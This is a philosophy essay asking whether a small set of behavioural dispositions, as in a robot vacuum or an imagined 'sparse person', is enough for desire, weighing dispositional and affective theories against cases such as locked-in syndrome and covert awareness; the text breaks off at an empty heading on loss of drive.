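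Some of these explanations require strange beliefs, such as the belief that dirt will clog the wheels. One could ask an ordinary person whether she believed this, or see whether she ever checked the wheels. The vacuum has only five dispositions, so it does nothing else that could be evidence for or against the belief. On Stalnaker's definition of belief, if the strange belief and the desire to keep moving fit all five, the vacuum's behaviour doesn't rule them out.

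The sparse person raises the same problem. She may want the floor to be clean, she may want whatever signals dirt to her to stop, or she may want to keep walking. These are different desires because different events would fulfil them. Tape over a robot vacuum's sensor, for example, would stop the dirt signal but leave the floor dirty. Unless there is a fact about whether the vacuum wants a clean floor or an end to the signal, we can't say whether the tape gives it what it wants.

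Two more dispositions could be enough to choose among the three answers. A vacuum that would peel the tape off its sensor seems to care about the floor, while one that would go looking for tape seems to care about the sensor. If the vacuum would also leave a treadmill to clean a dirty room, it probably doesn't just want to keep moving. But the added dispositions would also allow new answers. The vacuum that peels off the tape might want its sensor to be both uncovered and quiet, or the peeling might only be a sixth reflex that darkness sets off.

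Adding a sixth reflex, or dozens more, would not do much to show that the person has desires. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, asks whether a monkey that gives a warning cry wants its companions to believe there is a leopard nearby or merely wants them to climb a tree. Watching it cry a hundred more times in the same situation wouldn't help answer this. One would need to see it cry when its companions could use the information in some other way, so that they wouldn't always be likely to climb trees.

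Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, points out that it is too generous to credit a thermostat with beliefs about a room's temperature, because the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving it an eye that can spot shivering people, some facts about geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do, until in practice only one interpretation is left. Dennett adds that the additions never rule out every other interpretation in principle. No particular number of dispositions makes it clear what a system wants, but any system whose desires were clear would have far more than five.

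Stalnaker has another way to narrow down the possibilities. Stanley explains that Stalnaker thinks a belief is also a state that indicates something, as the rings in a tree indicate its age. In the best conditions, someone is in that state only if what it indicates is true, and because it is true. This gives some reason to say that the vacuum's reading is about dirt. But in the best conditions, the reading also occurs only if particles are hitting the sensor, so it could equally be about the sensor. A narrow dispositionalist can't appeal to the sparse person's experience to settle what she wants, even though she can see the dirt.

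A dispositionalist could accept that what the sparse person wants is indeterminate. Dennett thinks that there is sometimes no fact about exactly what a person believes or desires, and Bennett agrees that if no evidence could decide between two beliefs, neither is the right one. But Dennett's examples are people who contradict or deceive themselves on some subject, and they have many other beliefs and desires that are clear. The sparse person has no clear desires at all. Anyone who claims that she has desires would have to say that she wants something even though there is no good answer to what she wants.

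### Theories that require more structure

Dennett describes three ways to predict what something will do. We can use physics, assume it will work as designed, or treat it as a rational agent and ask what it ought to do given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. He calls the third the intentional strategy. In his view, something really does have beliefs if this strategy reliably predicts a lot of its behaviour.

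This seems to attribute beliefs and desires to too many things. Dennett considers the lectern in his lecture room. If we treat it as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it won't move. He replies that we already knew it wouldn't move and chose the belief and the desire to fit. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute to him the more general condition that treating something as having beliefs and desires must explain its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact does.

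The vacuum fails this condition. Five simple rules predict everything it does, so supposing that it wants a clean floor adds nothing. It can even make predictions worse, since someone might then expect the vacuum to keep a muddy dog out of the room. The sparse person fails for the same reason. However, Dennett also applies the intentional strategy to clams and thermostats, which he treats as very poor examples of things with beliefs and desires, so he may allow her desires of an equally poor kind, and her experience makes no difference to either conclusion.

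Bennett, who otherwise sides with Dennett, wants a firm rule that would exclude thermostats. He says we can attribute wants to something only if doing so unifies behaviour that would otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose that whenever a sea creature detects a certain chemical, it waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth. That one pattern covers all the behaviour, so there is no reason to say that the creature wants food. It would be different if the creature got food in many ways, in response to many kinds of stimulus, and these episodes had nothing in common except that in each one it could do something to get food.

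Most of the sparse person's behaviour is like the waving of the tentacles. Her trips to the chair are a better candidate for desire. She turns left if she starts from the kitchen and right if she starts from the hall, and these movements have in common that they take her to the chair. But the same stimulus, low energy, sets off every trip. And if she finds the chair by steering towards a signal, as many robot vacuums find their docks, a single rule also covers the route, so by Bennett's standard she doesn't want to reach the chair.

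Donald Davidson's requirements are much stricter. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that, like Dennett, he connects having beliefs and desires with behaving in ways that an interpreter could see as rational. But he also thinks that no one can have just one belief or desire, because each depends on many others. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he discusses a dog that chases a cat and then barks up an oak tree. He argues that to believe the cat went up the oak, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and that they burn. He also argues that a creature with any beliefs must understand that beliefs can be false, and he doubts that this is possible without language.

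Davidson would have to conclude that the sparse person wants nothing. To want a clean floor, she would need a network of beliefs about floors, dirt and cleanliness, which she lacks. A newborn baby lacks such a network too, so anyone who is sure that a newborn wants milk will think Davidson requires too much. They will need some other reason to deny that the sparse person wants anything.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Schroeder identifies a single dopamine-releasing system in the brain as the common cause of several things people associate with desire, including action, pleasure and some kinds of attention. The output of this system drives a form of unconscious learning, and Schroeder concludes that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive this learning. For example, Nora wants tea if getting it reinforces whatever she did to get it, making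 her more likely to do it again. In his view, her actions and feelings are normal effects of the desire but aren't part of it.

Neither the basic vacuum nor the sparse person learns, so on this theory neither has desires. No matter how often she rests in her chair, her tendency to go there never gets stronger or weaker. According to the encyclopedia, Schroeder's theory allows that a creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires if it represented things and learned in the right way. So if the smell of coffee acted as a reward in the sparse person's brain and gradually changed which sounds caught her attention, she would want coffee. But she would then have a capacity for learning that the vacuum lacks, and that capacity would give her the desire whether or not she was conscious.

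A more recent proposal could separate her from the vacuum without appealing to consciousness. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, reports that Dennett came to think late in his career that real minds need parts that themselves have simple forms of caring and agency. The abstract develops this into the view that complex desires must consist of simpler ones. A volunteer club's goals, for example, come from its members, so they change when members join or leave. By contrast, a corporation pursues profit whoever works for it, and false numbers in a spreadsheet could make it seem to have succeeded. A piece of tape could similarly make a vacuum seem to have met its goal. The sparse person, unlike the vacuum, has living cells that work to keep themselves going, so she might meet the requirement for simple caring parts. But it's hard to see how her tendency to sweep could consist of anything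 her cells care about.

### Whether a disposition is enough

In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Warren Quinn imagines a man who is disposed to try to turn on a nearby radio whenever he sees that it is off. He doesn't do it to hear music, the news, or anything else. Quinn thinks this disposition gives the man no reason to turn on a radio. Many readers also conclude that the man doesn't really want the radios on.

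If they are right, Quinn's man is a problem for the sufficiency claim, because he is conscious. He sees the radio, feels the switch under his finger and hears the sound, so he has an ordinary person's experience as well as the disposition. If he still doesn't want the radio on, there is little reason to think the sparse person would want a clean floor.

Dispositionalists can reply that the man in Quinn's example does want the radio on, but the desire is pointless. Quinn's argument is mainly about reasons, and a desire may not give someone a reason to act on it. A person who feels compelled to check the stove for the tenth time arguably wants to check it, although she knows it is off. This reply works well if wanting is simply being moved to do something, and less well if wanting includes finding the thing attractive, a distinction Mogensen draws.

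In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley also holds that being motivated to do something is enough for wanting to do it. He gives the example of cleaners who want to empty an office bin because their boss has told them to. They don't expect to enjoy it, and the full bin doesn't upset them. But motivation may be more than a disposition. People are disposed to kick when tapped below the knee, and nobody would say that they are motivated to kick.

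Quinn's man falls between the cleaners and the knee reflex. He tries to turn the radio on, which suggests that if the switch were stuck, he would press harder or look for the plug. The sparse person never changes her method, so her tendency to linger over dirt could be more like a reflex, even if Quinn's man wants the radio on.

### Whether a disposition is necessary

Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are meant to show that someone can have desires without being disposed to do anything. In *Mental Reality* (1994), he describes them as intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground, who take a deep interest in the local weather. They have thoughts, feelings, and hopes about whether it will rain. Their bodies are incapable of behaviour and, unlike a paralysed person who strains to move, they have no dispositions to behave. Even so, a Weather Watcher who hopes for sun and is delighted when the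 clouds part seems to want sunshine.

Roughley agrees that Strawson has refuted the idea that wanting is essentially a disposition to act. But he thinks the same method works against Strawson's own view, on which wanting has a special connection with pleasure. Roughley imagines "Disaffected Weather Watchers", who have lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure but still set standards for the weather and notice whether it meets them. He thinks they still want things, because wanting is having an attitude that one could express as "Let it be the case that the sun shines".

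On Roughley's account, a creature can want something only if it can have beliefs, because wanting requires some conception of things being one way or another. The Weather Watchers have such a conception, but the sparse person seems not to. She hears the rain on the window but sets no standard that the weather could fail to meet.

A dispositionalist could reply that the Watchers have wishes, which are not quite desires, but this looks like changing the definition to avoid a counterexample. A more convincing reply is that a disposition doesn't have to be a disposition to move. The Watchers can presumably pay closer attention to the clouds, work out whether it will rain and dwell on the thought of sunshine. If these tendencies are enough for desire, Strawson has refuted only theories limited to outward behaviour, and narrow dispositionalism, which includes tendencies to think, would survive.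 But this reply doesn't support attributing more desires to the sparse person, because she has almost none of these tendencies.

Ordinary people also seem to have desires that they can't act on. In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan (2007) mentions the desire for the past to have been different and the desire for the sun to shine on some day in the remote future. He distinguishes whimsical desires from deep ones that people are equally unable to fulfill. Bereaved people can't bring the dead back, but grief usually makes them do something. Someone with a whimsical desire about the distant future may not be inclined to do anything.

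Milligan responds to the objection that these are idle speculations with a story about a man whose best friend has written a paper arguing that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. The man wants his friend to be right, so once he understands the paper, he wants the substance to be water, although he has no interest of his own in the planet. His desire is serious because the friendship is serious, but he can do nothing to make the substance water, and he may not even be frustrated enough to pace up and down.

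A dispositionalist can say that a person with very few dispositions would act if he believed that acting would help. Milligan thinks this makes dispositions too easy to have. By similar reasoning, he says, he himself is now disposed to create universes, since he would create them if he became a god interested in doing so. To block such claims, he adopts Strawson's rule that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent. Without this rule, a pile of chemicals with the same makeup as an opera-goer's body would be disposed to applaud.

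Milligan adds the rule that the triggering conditions can't include changes in someone's beliefs about what is desirable or which actions would work. Gandhi might have tried to kill people if he had come to believe that murder was desirable, but he wasn't disposed to murder. At most, such people are disposed to acquire a disposition. Milligan cites Smith as calling this distinction a quibble.

The part of the rule about what is desirable is convincing, but the part about which actions would work seems too strict. Suppose Nora is staying at a friend's house and doesn't know where the tea is. When she hears that it's in the left-hand cupboard, she goes there. The news changes her belief about how to get tea, but she was already disposed to do whatever she thought would get her some. Milligan's man may likewise be disposed to do whatever he thinks would make his friend's theory true, even if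 he never thinks of a way to do it.

This reply can't be extended to the sparse person. If she has a headache, she is not disposed to do anything about it, even if someone offers her a pill and explains that it will help. She would reach for the pill only if she first gained the capacity to understand the offer and act on it, which is close to the transformation that Strawson's rule excludes. A narrow dispositionalist can therefore say that Milligan's man wants a distant substance to be water, but not that the sparse person wants her headache to end.

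Conflicting desires raise another doubt about whether desire requires a disposition. Someone may want coffee because she loves the taste and also want to avoid it because she wants to sleep. If she doesn't drink the coffee, it may seem that she was never disposed to drink it. Ashwell (2009), in *Desires and Dispositions*, argues that a single object can have conflicting dispositions, and that having conflicting desires involves having conflicting dispositions to act. On this account, the woman is disposed both to drink the coffee and to avoid it, but she acts on only one of these dispositions.

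This helps dispositionalists, but it also means that conflict between dispositions is not a sign of a richer mind. Suppose the sparse person finds a dirty patch at the top of the stairs. She is disposed both to linger there and to back away. If the tendency to back away is always stronger, as it must be for a vacuum to avoid falling down them, she retreats and the patch stays dirty. An ordinary person might be sorry to leave it, or come back later with a long-handled brush. The sparse person does neither, but a narrow dispositionalist who credits her with desires must still say that she wanted to stay.

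## Desire as felt attraction, and its link to action

An ordinary person who has to leave a dirty patch at the top of the stairs may regret it. On action-based theories of desire, her regret is at most a side effect of wanting the patch clean, but on rival theories, wanting consists in feelings like this. If one of these rival theories is true, the vacuum wants nothing, while the sparse person could want many things unrelated to sweeping.

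### Pleasure in what one wants

On the simplest hedonic theory of desire, to want something to be true is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true. Nora wants tea if she would be pleased to find a cup in front of her. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini classify this theory as a form of wide dispositionalism and cite John Stuart Mill and Galen Strawson as sources for it.

Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, argues for a different version. He imagines Charlotte, who wants to watch an obscure sport called bossaball again, but only because she doesn't know whether she will ever get the chance. She would lose interest if she learned either that she would or that she wouldn't. So she wants to watch bossaball even though believing she would watch it wouldn't please her. Smithies concludes that to want something is to feel, or be disposed to feel, pleasure in what one imagines when one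 imagines having it, or displeasure in what one imagines when one imagines its absence.

The person has to take pleasure in the thing imagined. If a quirk of the brain gave a man pleasant sensations in his toes whenever he imagined rain, it wouldn't follow that he wanted rain.

One of Smithies's arguments is about self-knowledge. A woman deciding whether she wants another glass of wine can imagine drinking it and notice how she feels. Anyone else would have to ask her or watch what she does. Smithies thinks this difference is hard to explain if her desire is only a disposition to act, because she would then have to work out what she was disposed to do.

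In the feeling version of the case, the sparse person has plenty of desires on the simple hedonic theory. The smell of coffee pleases her, so she wants there to be coffee, and her headache displeases her, so she wants it gone. She has fewer desires on Smithies's version, which also requires imagination. Picturing a cup of coffee may be part of having human-like experience, but imagining that a friend will visit next week requires thoughts about next week, which she doesn't have. Perhaps the visit would please her if she could imagine it, but she would need a new capacity to do so. Her desires would be limited to things she can sense or picture. In the sensory version of the case, nothing pleases or displeases her, so on either theory she wants nothing.

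### Attraction and aversion

In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss base desire on attraction and aversion instead of pleasure. Someone may feel attracted to retirement and then find it boring, or dread a cocktail party and then enjoy it. On their theory, a basic desire is a feeling of attraction or aversion, or a disposition to have such a feeling. They call a desire basic if the person doesn't want the thing for some further reason.

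Desire requires a feeling for or against something, not just experience. When someone massages your shoulders for too long, the sensation that felt good starts to feel bad. A person in the sensory version would feel the pressure throughout, but would never like or dislike it.

Smithies and Weiss argue from the connection between desires and reasons. Quinn was unsure whether the man who turns on radios has a desire to do so, and their argument is meant to settle the question:

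1. Every basic desire gives a person some reason to act, without needing support from any other reason.
2. Only feelings of attraction and aversion, and dispositions to have them, can do this.
3. Therefore, every basic desire is a feeling of attraction or aversion, or a disposition to have one.

They defend the second premise by ruling out the alternatives. A bare disposition to turn on radios provides no reason to do so, because if the man asked himself what was good about turning them on, he would find nothing. A neutral experience doesn't provide a reason by itself either. Someone who sees a person suffering and feels nothing needs a further reason to think that helping would be good. A belief that something is good can support acting, but only if the belief has grounds.

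The first premise is easier to resist. Davidson described a man with a yen to drink a can of paint, and many people would say that he has no reason to drink it. Smithies and Weiss reply that he has a reason, but knowing that the paint would make him sick gives him a much stronger reason not to. Someone who finds this hard to believe can say that some desires provide no reasons, including the desire of the man with the radios.

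The sparse person's inability to reflect is compatible with their theory. On that theory, people have a reason to act only if reflection would make it rational for them to believe they have one. But it can be rational for people to believe something they can't work out. Dr Watson, for example, has the same evidence against Moriarty as Sherlock Holmes, although only Holmes can draw the right conclusion from it. Likewise, the sparse person's headache could give her a reason to want relief even though she will never think about reasons.

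If Smithies and Weiss are right, the plain sufficiency claim is false. In the sensory version, the person is fully conscious and has all five dispositions, but nothing attracts or repels her, so she has no basic desires. In the feeling version, she has desires, but not because of the five dispositions, since she would want her headache to end even if she never moved.

Smithies supports this with a variation on Lewis's madman. In this version, the madman feels ordinary pain when he holds his hand over a flame but is motivated to keep it there. Smithies thinks he still wants the pain to stop, because it feels as awful to him as it would to anyone. If so, a woman who simply leaves her hand on a hot stove can also want her pain to stop.

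### Desires that are only partly there

Other theories treat feelings as one part of desire among several. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, argues that a belief involves dispositions to act, think and have experiences. He extends this account to desire and other attitudes in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*. Each attitude has a stereotype, a collection of dispositions that people ordinarily associate with it. Someone has the attitude, at least for the most part, if her dispositions match the stereotype closely enough and in the right respects.

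A person who wants a clean floor would typically sweep it, buy a new broom when the old one wore out, plan when to mop, and feel annoyed if somebody walked across it in muddy boots. In the feeling version, the sparse person might sweep and feel annoyed, but she would never buy a broom or make a plan. On Schwitzgebel's account, this partial match could make her a borderline case, where it isn't quite right to say either that she wants a clean floor or that she doesn't. In the sensory version, she matches little of the stereotype beyond the sweeping, so she is hardly a better candidate for having the desire than the vacuum is.

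Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that Schwitzgebel needs to include experience. They point out that dispositions to think can answer many objections to theories based only on behaviour, and they know of no argument from him that adding experience explains more. If they are right, the sparse person's annoyance does not count towards her wanting a clean floor.

In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) reject Schwitzgebel's account of belief and dispute his claim that it has an advantage over representationalism. Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an inner representation with the right causal role. A representationalist about desire would look for a state inside the sparse person that represents a clean floor and makes her sweep. Her feelings might be evidence of that state, but she could be in it without having those feelings.

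### Passing feelings and standing desires

People still want things when they feel nothing about them. Smithies and Weiss describe someone with a standing aversion to tomatoes who fills her plate at a salad bar while absorbed in conversation. She isn't thinking about how tomatoes taste, but she still has a reason to avoid them, because the thought of eating one would revolt her. Her standing desire to avoid tomatoes is this disposition to feel revulsion, while the revulsion itself is a passing episode.

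In the feeling version, the sparse person could have standing desires of this sort. If the smell of coffee attracts her whenever she notices it, she has a stable disposition to feel attracted to coffee, even though she never goes to get any.

Suppose instead that her feelings follow no pattern. Coffee attracts her at nine o'clock and repels her a minute later. Then she feels drawn to the curtains, then to the traffic noise. Nothing about her makes one of these feelings more likely than another.

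On Smithies's theory, each feeling is a desire while it lasts. His work with Weiss is less clear. They allow that a basic desire can be a feeling, but they also describe desires as dispositions distinct from the feelings those dispositions cause. If only dispositions count as desires, the person with very few dispositions has a stream of feelings but no desires.

Schwitzgebel describes a similar gap between judging and believing. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he considers people who sincerely judge that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if they weren't. He thinks it isn't quite right to say either that they have the belief or that they lack it. A sincere feeling of attraction might likewise fall short of a standing desire.

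The sparse person most plausibly has a series of very short desires. If coffee attracts her for three seconds and someone brings her a cup an hour later, she isn't getting something she wants. But a headache lasts, and so does her aversion to it. Anyone who stops the headache gives her what she wants at that moment. Still, a stream of changing attractions doesn't make her someone who wants coffee in the way Nora wants tea.

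### What her feelings are about

The sparse person's behaviour is compatible with her wanting a clean floor, wanting the dirt signal to stop or wanting to keep walking. Her experience might rule some of these out. According to the thesis of phenomenal intentionality, what a conscious mental episode is about depends on what it is like to have it. For example, two people may stare silently at the same wall while one pictures a lemon and the other a bell. They behave the same way, but their experiences differ, and that difference seems to settle what each is picturing. Schiller sets out this thesis in *Phenomenal Dispositions* before criticising one extension of it.

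Smithies and Weiss similarly hold that part of what a feeling is about depends only on its conscious character, although another part may depend on the world around the person. Suppose the sparse person has a double in a world where a grey fungus looks exactly like dust. Both women feel the same attraction to boards without grey stuff on them, but the sparse person's feeling concerns dust and her double's concerns fungus.

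If the sparse person feels drawn to bare, shining floorboards, her feeling is about the boards, not about a sensor or walking. Putting tape over a sensor would not give her what attracts her. So in the feeling version, her experience could determine what she desires even though her behaviour could not.

The sparse person might still want only for the floor to look a certain way, rather than to be clean. If the look of the boards attracts her, throwing a rug over the dirt would change the look just as sweeping would. An ordinary person can explain that she wants the dirt gone, not hidden, because she knows that it would still be under the rug. The sparse person doesn't conclude that the dirt would still be there, so she can't explain her desire in this way.

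Phenomenal intentionality helps even less in the sensory version. It explains how her visual experience can be about dirt, but seeing dirt isn't the same as wanting to be rid of it.

It is also harder to explain what standing states are about, since they aren't conscious episodes. Some defenders of phenomenal intentionality say that a belief gets its content from the conscious judgements it disposes someone to make. Schiller objects that people can believe things without being disposed to judge them. Smithies and Weiss similarly propose that a standing desire gets its object from the feelings it is disposed to cause. If some desires don't dispose people to feel anything, those desires must get their objects in some other way.

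On their proposal, the sparse person's tendency to linger over dirt has an object only if it is connected with her feelings about the floor, and her being conscious is not enough to give it one.

### Clean floors and music

We can test whether this connection matters by imagining two women, Anna and Maya, who both have exactly the vacuum's five dispositions. When Anna nears a dirty patch, the dirt bothers her and the clean boards beside it attract her. She feels a small satisfaction when the patch is gone. Maya makes the same movements while absorbed in cello music from next door. She longs for a certain phrase to return and is delighted when it does, but she never feels anything about the floor.

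The plain sufficiency claim implies that Anna and Maya both want a clean floor. That seems right about Anna but wrong about Maya. Maya may want to hear the phrase again, but that desire is unrelated to her sweeping.

Many people listen to music while sweeping and still want the floor to be clean. They would be annoyed if someone walked across it in muddy boots, just as the woman at the salad bar would be revolted if she thought about eating a tomato. Maya would not be annoyed by the boots even if the music stopped, because she has no standing disposition to care about the floor.

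A defender of the plain claim could insist that Maya wants a clean floor in a weaker sense, the sense in which cleaners want to empty an office bin when they do it only because their boss told them to. But then they should admit that the vacuum wants a clean floor too.

The comparison suggests that unrelated experience doesn't affect what someone wants, much as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think a white visual field wouldn't affect a zombie's wellbeing.

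The experience also has to be favourable, or its absence unfavourable. Smithies and Weiss distinguish compulsion from attraction by pointing out that someone can feel an irresistible urge to vomit without seeing anything good about it. Suppose a third woman feels an irresistible urge to sweep. Her experience is about sweeping and may make her sweep, but it doesn't follow that she wants to sweep or wants the floor clean.

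It is less obvious whether the feelings must also cause the movements. Suppose a reflex moves Anna's legs and arms, and she would make the same movements even if the dirt didn't bother her. She would be like a passenger who is glad that the train is going to her town. She still seems to want a clean floor. Smithies would agree, since he thinks the Weather Watchers' feelings about sunshine could be desires even if they had no effects. But in this case Anna's dispositions contribute nothing to her desire.

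An experience can help cause behavior that serves a goal without being a desire for that goal, if the experience isn't about the goal. Suppose the music makes Maya slow down whenever it gets louder, and by coincidence it always gets louder when she reaches dirt. Her experience of the music now helps cause her to linger there, but she still doesn't want the floor to be clean.

Even feelings about the right thing can cause the right behaviour by luck. Imagine that Anna's disgust at dirt makes her knees lock, so that she stays on the dirty patch while her arms go on sweeping. Her disgust is about the dirt and leads to its removal, but it would have locked her knees even if she had been holding an umbrella instead of a broom. She may want the dirt gone, but she isn't staying there in order to remove it.

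The sufficiency claim therefore needs a further condition. The revised claim is that a small set of dispositions to act is enough for someone to want a thing if two things are true:

- She is disposed to feel attracted to it, or averse to its absence.
- Those feelings lead her to act in ways that tend to bring it about, and they do so because of what they are about.

How much the revised claim adds depends on the theory of desire. Some theories are mixed, so that wanting something requires both a feeling about it and a motivation to get it. Quinn leans towards this view in some cases. He says we might not speak of desire if seeing something as good came with no appetite for it.

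| Theory | Does Anna want a clean floor? | Does Maya want a clean floor? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Yes, if five dispositions are enough | Yes, if five dispositions are enough |
| Smithies and Weiss | Yes, because of her feelings alone | No |
| Schwitzgebel | Borderline | Hardly more than the vacuum does |
| Mixed theory | Yes, because of her feelings and dispositions together | No |

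Narrow dispositionalists hold that Anna doesn't need feelings to have desires, and Smithies and Weiss hold that she doesn't need dispositions to act. Consciousness and the dispositions each supply something that the other lacks only on a mixed theory, which is what the original claim was supposed to show. But mixed theories have a problem with the madman, who seems to want his pain to stop although he isn't motivated to stop it. A mixed theorist has to say that he suffers without wanting the pain to stop.

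### Desires without feelings

People seem to have desires they never feel. Smithies discusses Barbara, who is depressed and watches bossaball in a bar without enjoying it. When the bartender offers to change the channel, she asks him not to, but she feels nothing when he agrees. Smithies says that her depression masks a disposition to feel pleased. If the depression lifted, the feelings would return. A person in the sensory version has no such disposition.

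Some people might lack the feelings entirely and still pursue things with great determination. Smithies and Weiss accept that such people have motivational states that can explain their behaviour. But they deny that these states are desires in the ordinary sense, because they think ordinary desires give people reasons. Someone who already doubts that all desires give reasons will find this unconvincing.

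People also want unpleasant things for the sake of something else, such as cod liver oil for painful joints. Smithies and Weiss explain this as a basic desire to avoid the pain combined with a belief that the oil will help. This explanation doesn't apply to the sparse person, because she doesn't connect means with ends. If rest attracts her but the chair does not, she wants rest, but she doesn't want her walk to the chair as a way of getting it.

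Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that someone could be motivated by duty without any pleasure. Smithies and Weiss can reply that attraction isn't the same as enjoyment. They describe a firefighter who feels obliged to rescue a child from a burning building even though the attempt may kill him. He doesn't expect to enjoy the rescue, but they count his feeling of obligation as a way of feeling positively about it.

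A firefighter who felt nothing might still go in because he judged that he should. Smithies and Weiss allow that people can want things because they believe them to be good. *Artificial Persons* similarly says that caring for others does not reduce to having warm feelings towards them. A being without feelings could reliably consider other people's flourishing when deciding what to do. But both examples involve judging and deciding, so neither shows how the sparse person could have desires.

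The example of the advanced aliens poses a more difficult problem, because people could know about the aliens' desires without knowing whether the aliens were conscious. A defender of the affective theory might compare this to knowing that there is water in a glass without knowing that there is hydrogen in it. Smithies can't easily use this reply. He says of Strawson's hedonic theory that, if it were true, people could know it just by thinking about it. If the same is true of his own theory, anyone who knew that the aliens had desires could work out that they were disposed to have feelings.

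A better reply is that we would know only that the aliens had motivational states. That would be enough to predict that they would take our water, and we would naturally say that they wanted it, but we would not know whether they found it attractive. The drawback of this reply is that much ordinary talk about what others want would then be about something less than desire.

*Artificial Persons* argues that, for the purpose of cooperating on fair terms, felt experience adds nothing of note to a substitute that produces the same behaviour. That may be true of beings who can make and keep agreements. The sparse person can do neither, and when she has a headache, she does nothing that could serve as the substitute. If she wants the headache to end, it can only be because of how it feels.

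## Conditions in which feeling and action come apart

Some real illnesses and injuries also separate what people feel from what they do. Locked-in patients can hardly express their thoughts and feelings. Patients with certain kinds of brain damage can move and speak but almost never start to, and a few people feel pain without minding it. None of them is a sparse person, but each resembles one version of her in some way.

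### Locked-in syndrome

Locked-in syndrome usually follows a stroke in the brainstem. The patient is awake and thinks clearly, but she can't speak or move her limbs. In the classic form she can still blink or move her eyes up and down, which lets her answer questions and spell out words. In the total form she can't even move her eyes.

Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French patients' association. Of the 91 who replied, 65 gave answers complete enough to analyse. These 65 rated their lives on a scale from −5, the worst period they had ever had, to +5, the best period they remembered from before the illness. Forty-seven (72%) gave a rating of zero or higher, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

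The patients also told the researchers what they wanted: 58% did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, and four of the 59 who answered a question about euthanasia wished for it. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients reported being in pain, and most of the 25 had not told clinical staff. Yet 14 of them were willing to try treatments such as hypnosis or meditation. The patients' everyday behaviour probably would not have shown what they wanted.

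Bruno and colleagues warn that their figures may make life with the condition look better than it is. The unhappiest patients may not have replied, and those who did needed helpers to pass on their answers. Many were also less paralyzed than the classic description suggests, since 55% had recovered some speech and 70% some movement in their limbs. These problems make it hard to say how many locked-in patients are happy, but they matter less here, because even a few patients who clearly want something would show that desire can survive the loss of nearly all movement.

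A locked-in patient is a real example of a person who has dispositions but is blocked from acting on them. Giving her a way to spell out words doesn't alter her mind, but it lets her express opinions, plans and complaints, so she must already have had those dispositions.

Her case is also a reason to be careful with the thought experiment. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, note that patients report a better quality of life than carers and relatives assume. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a study that followed 39 patients for six years and found no correlation between their initial disability and their final quality of life. If relatives misjudge the inner life of someone they know well because she hardly moves, readers may also misjudge an imaginary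 woman who hardly responds to anything.

### Covert awareness

Some people with brain injuries can't blink on request. A patient in a vegetative state opens her eyes and has cycles of sleep and waking but shows no sign of awareness. A minimally conscious patient shows slight or inconsistent signs, such as following a moving object with her eyes.

In *Can she hear me?*, Hawkins (2026) recounts how researchers discovered that some of these patients are aware. In 2006, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues scanned the brain of a woman diagnosed as vegetative while asking her to imagine playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house. Her brain became active in the same areas as the brains of healthy volunteers. Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus on covert awareness*, report that five of the 54 patients in a later study could do this, and that one of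 the five answered yes-or-no questions about their own life by imagining different things for yes and no. The experts whom Schnakers and colleagues surveyed agreed to call the condition "covert awareness".

The largest study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), tested 353 adults at six centres with brain scans, electroencephalography (EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp) or both. Of the 241 patients who did not visibly follow commands, 60 (25%) responded to a command in their brain activity. Among the 140 of these who were in a coma or vegetative state, 28 (20%) responded. Hawkins writes that up to one in four vegetative patients may respond, but the 25% figure also covers minimally conscious patients.

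The tests can give both false negatives and false positives. Only 43 of 112 patients who followed commands at the bedside also passed on a scan or EEG, so the tests miss many people. Hawkins mentions a patient who failed such a test and said after recovering that she had understood the task and tried to do it. *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms* (Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues, 2026) applies ten published methods of analysis to EEG recordings from patients who had received no command. Seven methods gave a positive result for at most 6.9% of patients, but the other three did so for 14% to 23%. One of those three is a test from 2011 that Bodien and colleagues cite among the methods their centres had tried on healthy people, so some of their 60 patients may be false positives. Gorenshtein and colleagues did not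 examine brain scans, which provided the original evidence.

A patient who really passes the tennis-imagery test has far more than a few dispositions, because she has to understand the request, remember it and keep imagining tennis for minutes at a time. Like the locked-in patient, she is an example of the blocked version.

The sparse person would fail a test of awareness that asks patients to imagine playing tennis. She would hear the words but wouldn't imagine playing. The test detects awareness through a cognitive disposition, so it would miss someone who is aware but lacks that disposition. Most of the patients who fail may be unconscious, and others may have been too tired or distracted to keep up the task. But failing doesn't rule out that a few of them feel a great deal while thinking very little.

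Some scientists take this possibility seriously. Hawkins cites Jaak Panksepp and colleagues, who argue that structures beneath the brain's cortex take part in pain, emotion, hunger and thirst. If activity there is enough for feeling, a vegetative patient who grimaces when a nurse turns her over might be in pain with almost no thoughts about it. She would be close to the feeling version. But many doctors regard the grimace as a reflex, and in 1994 an official task force declared that such patients can't feel anything.

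### Loss of drive

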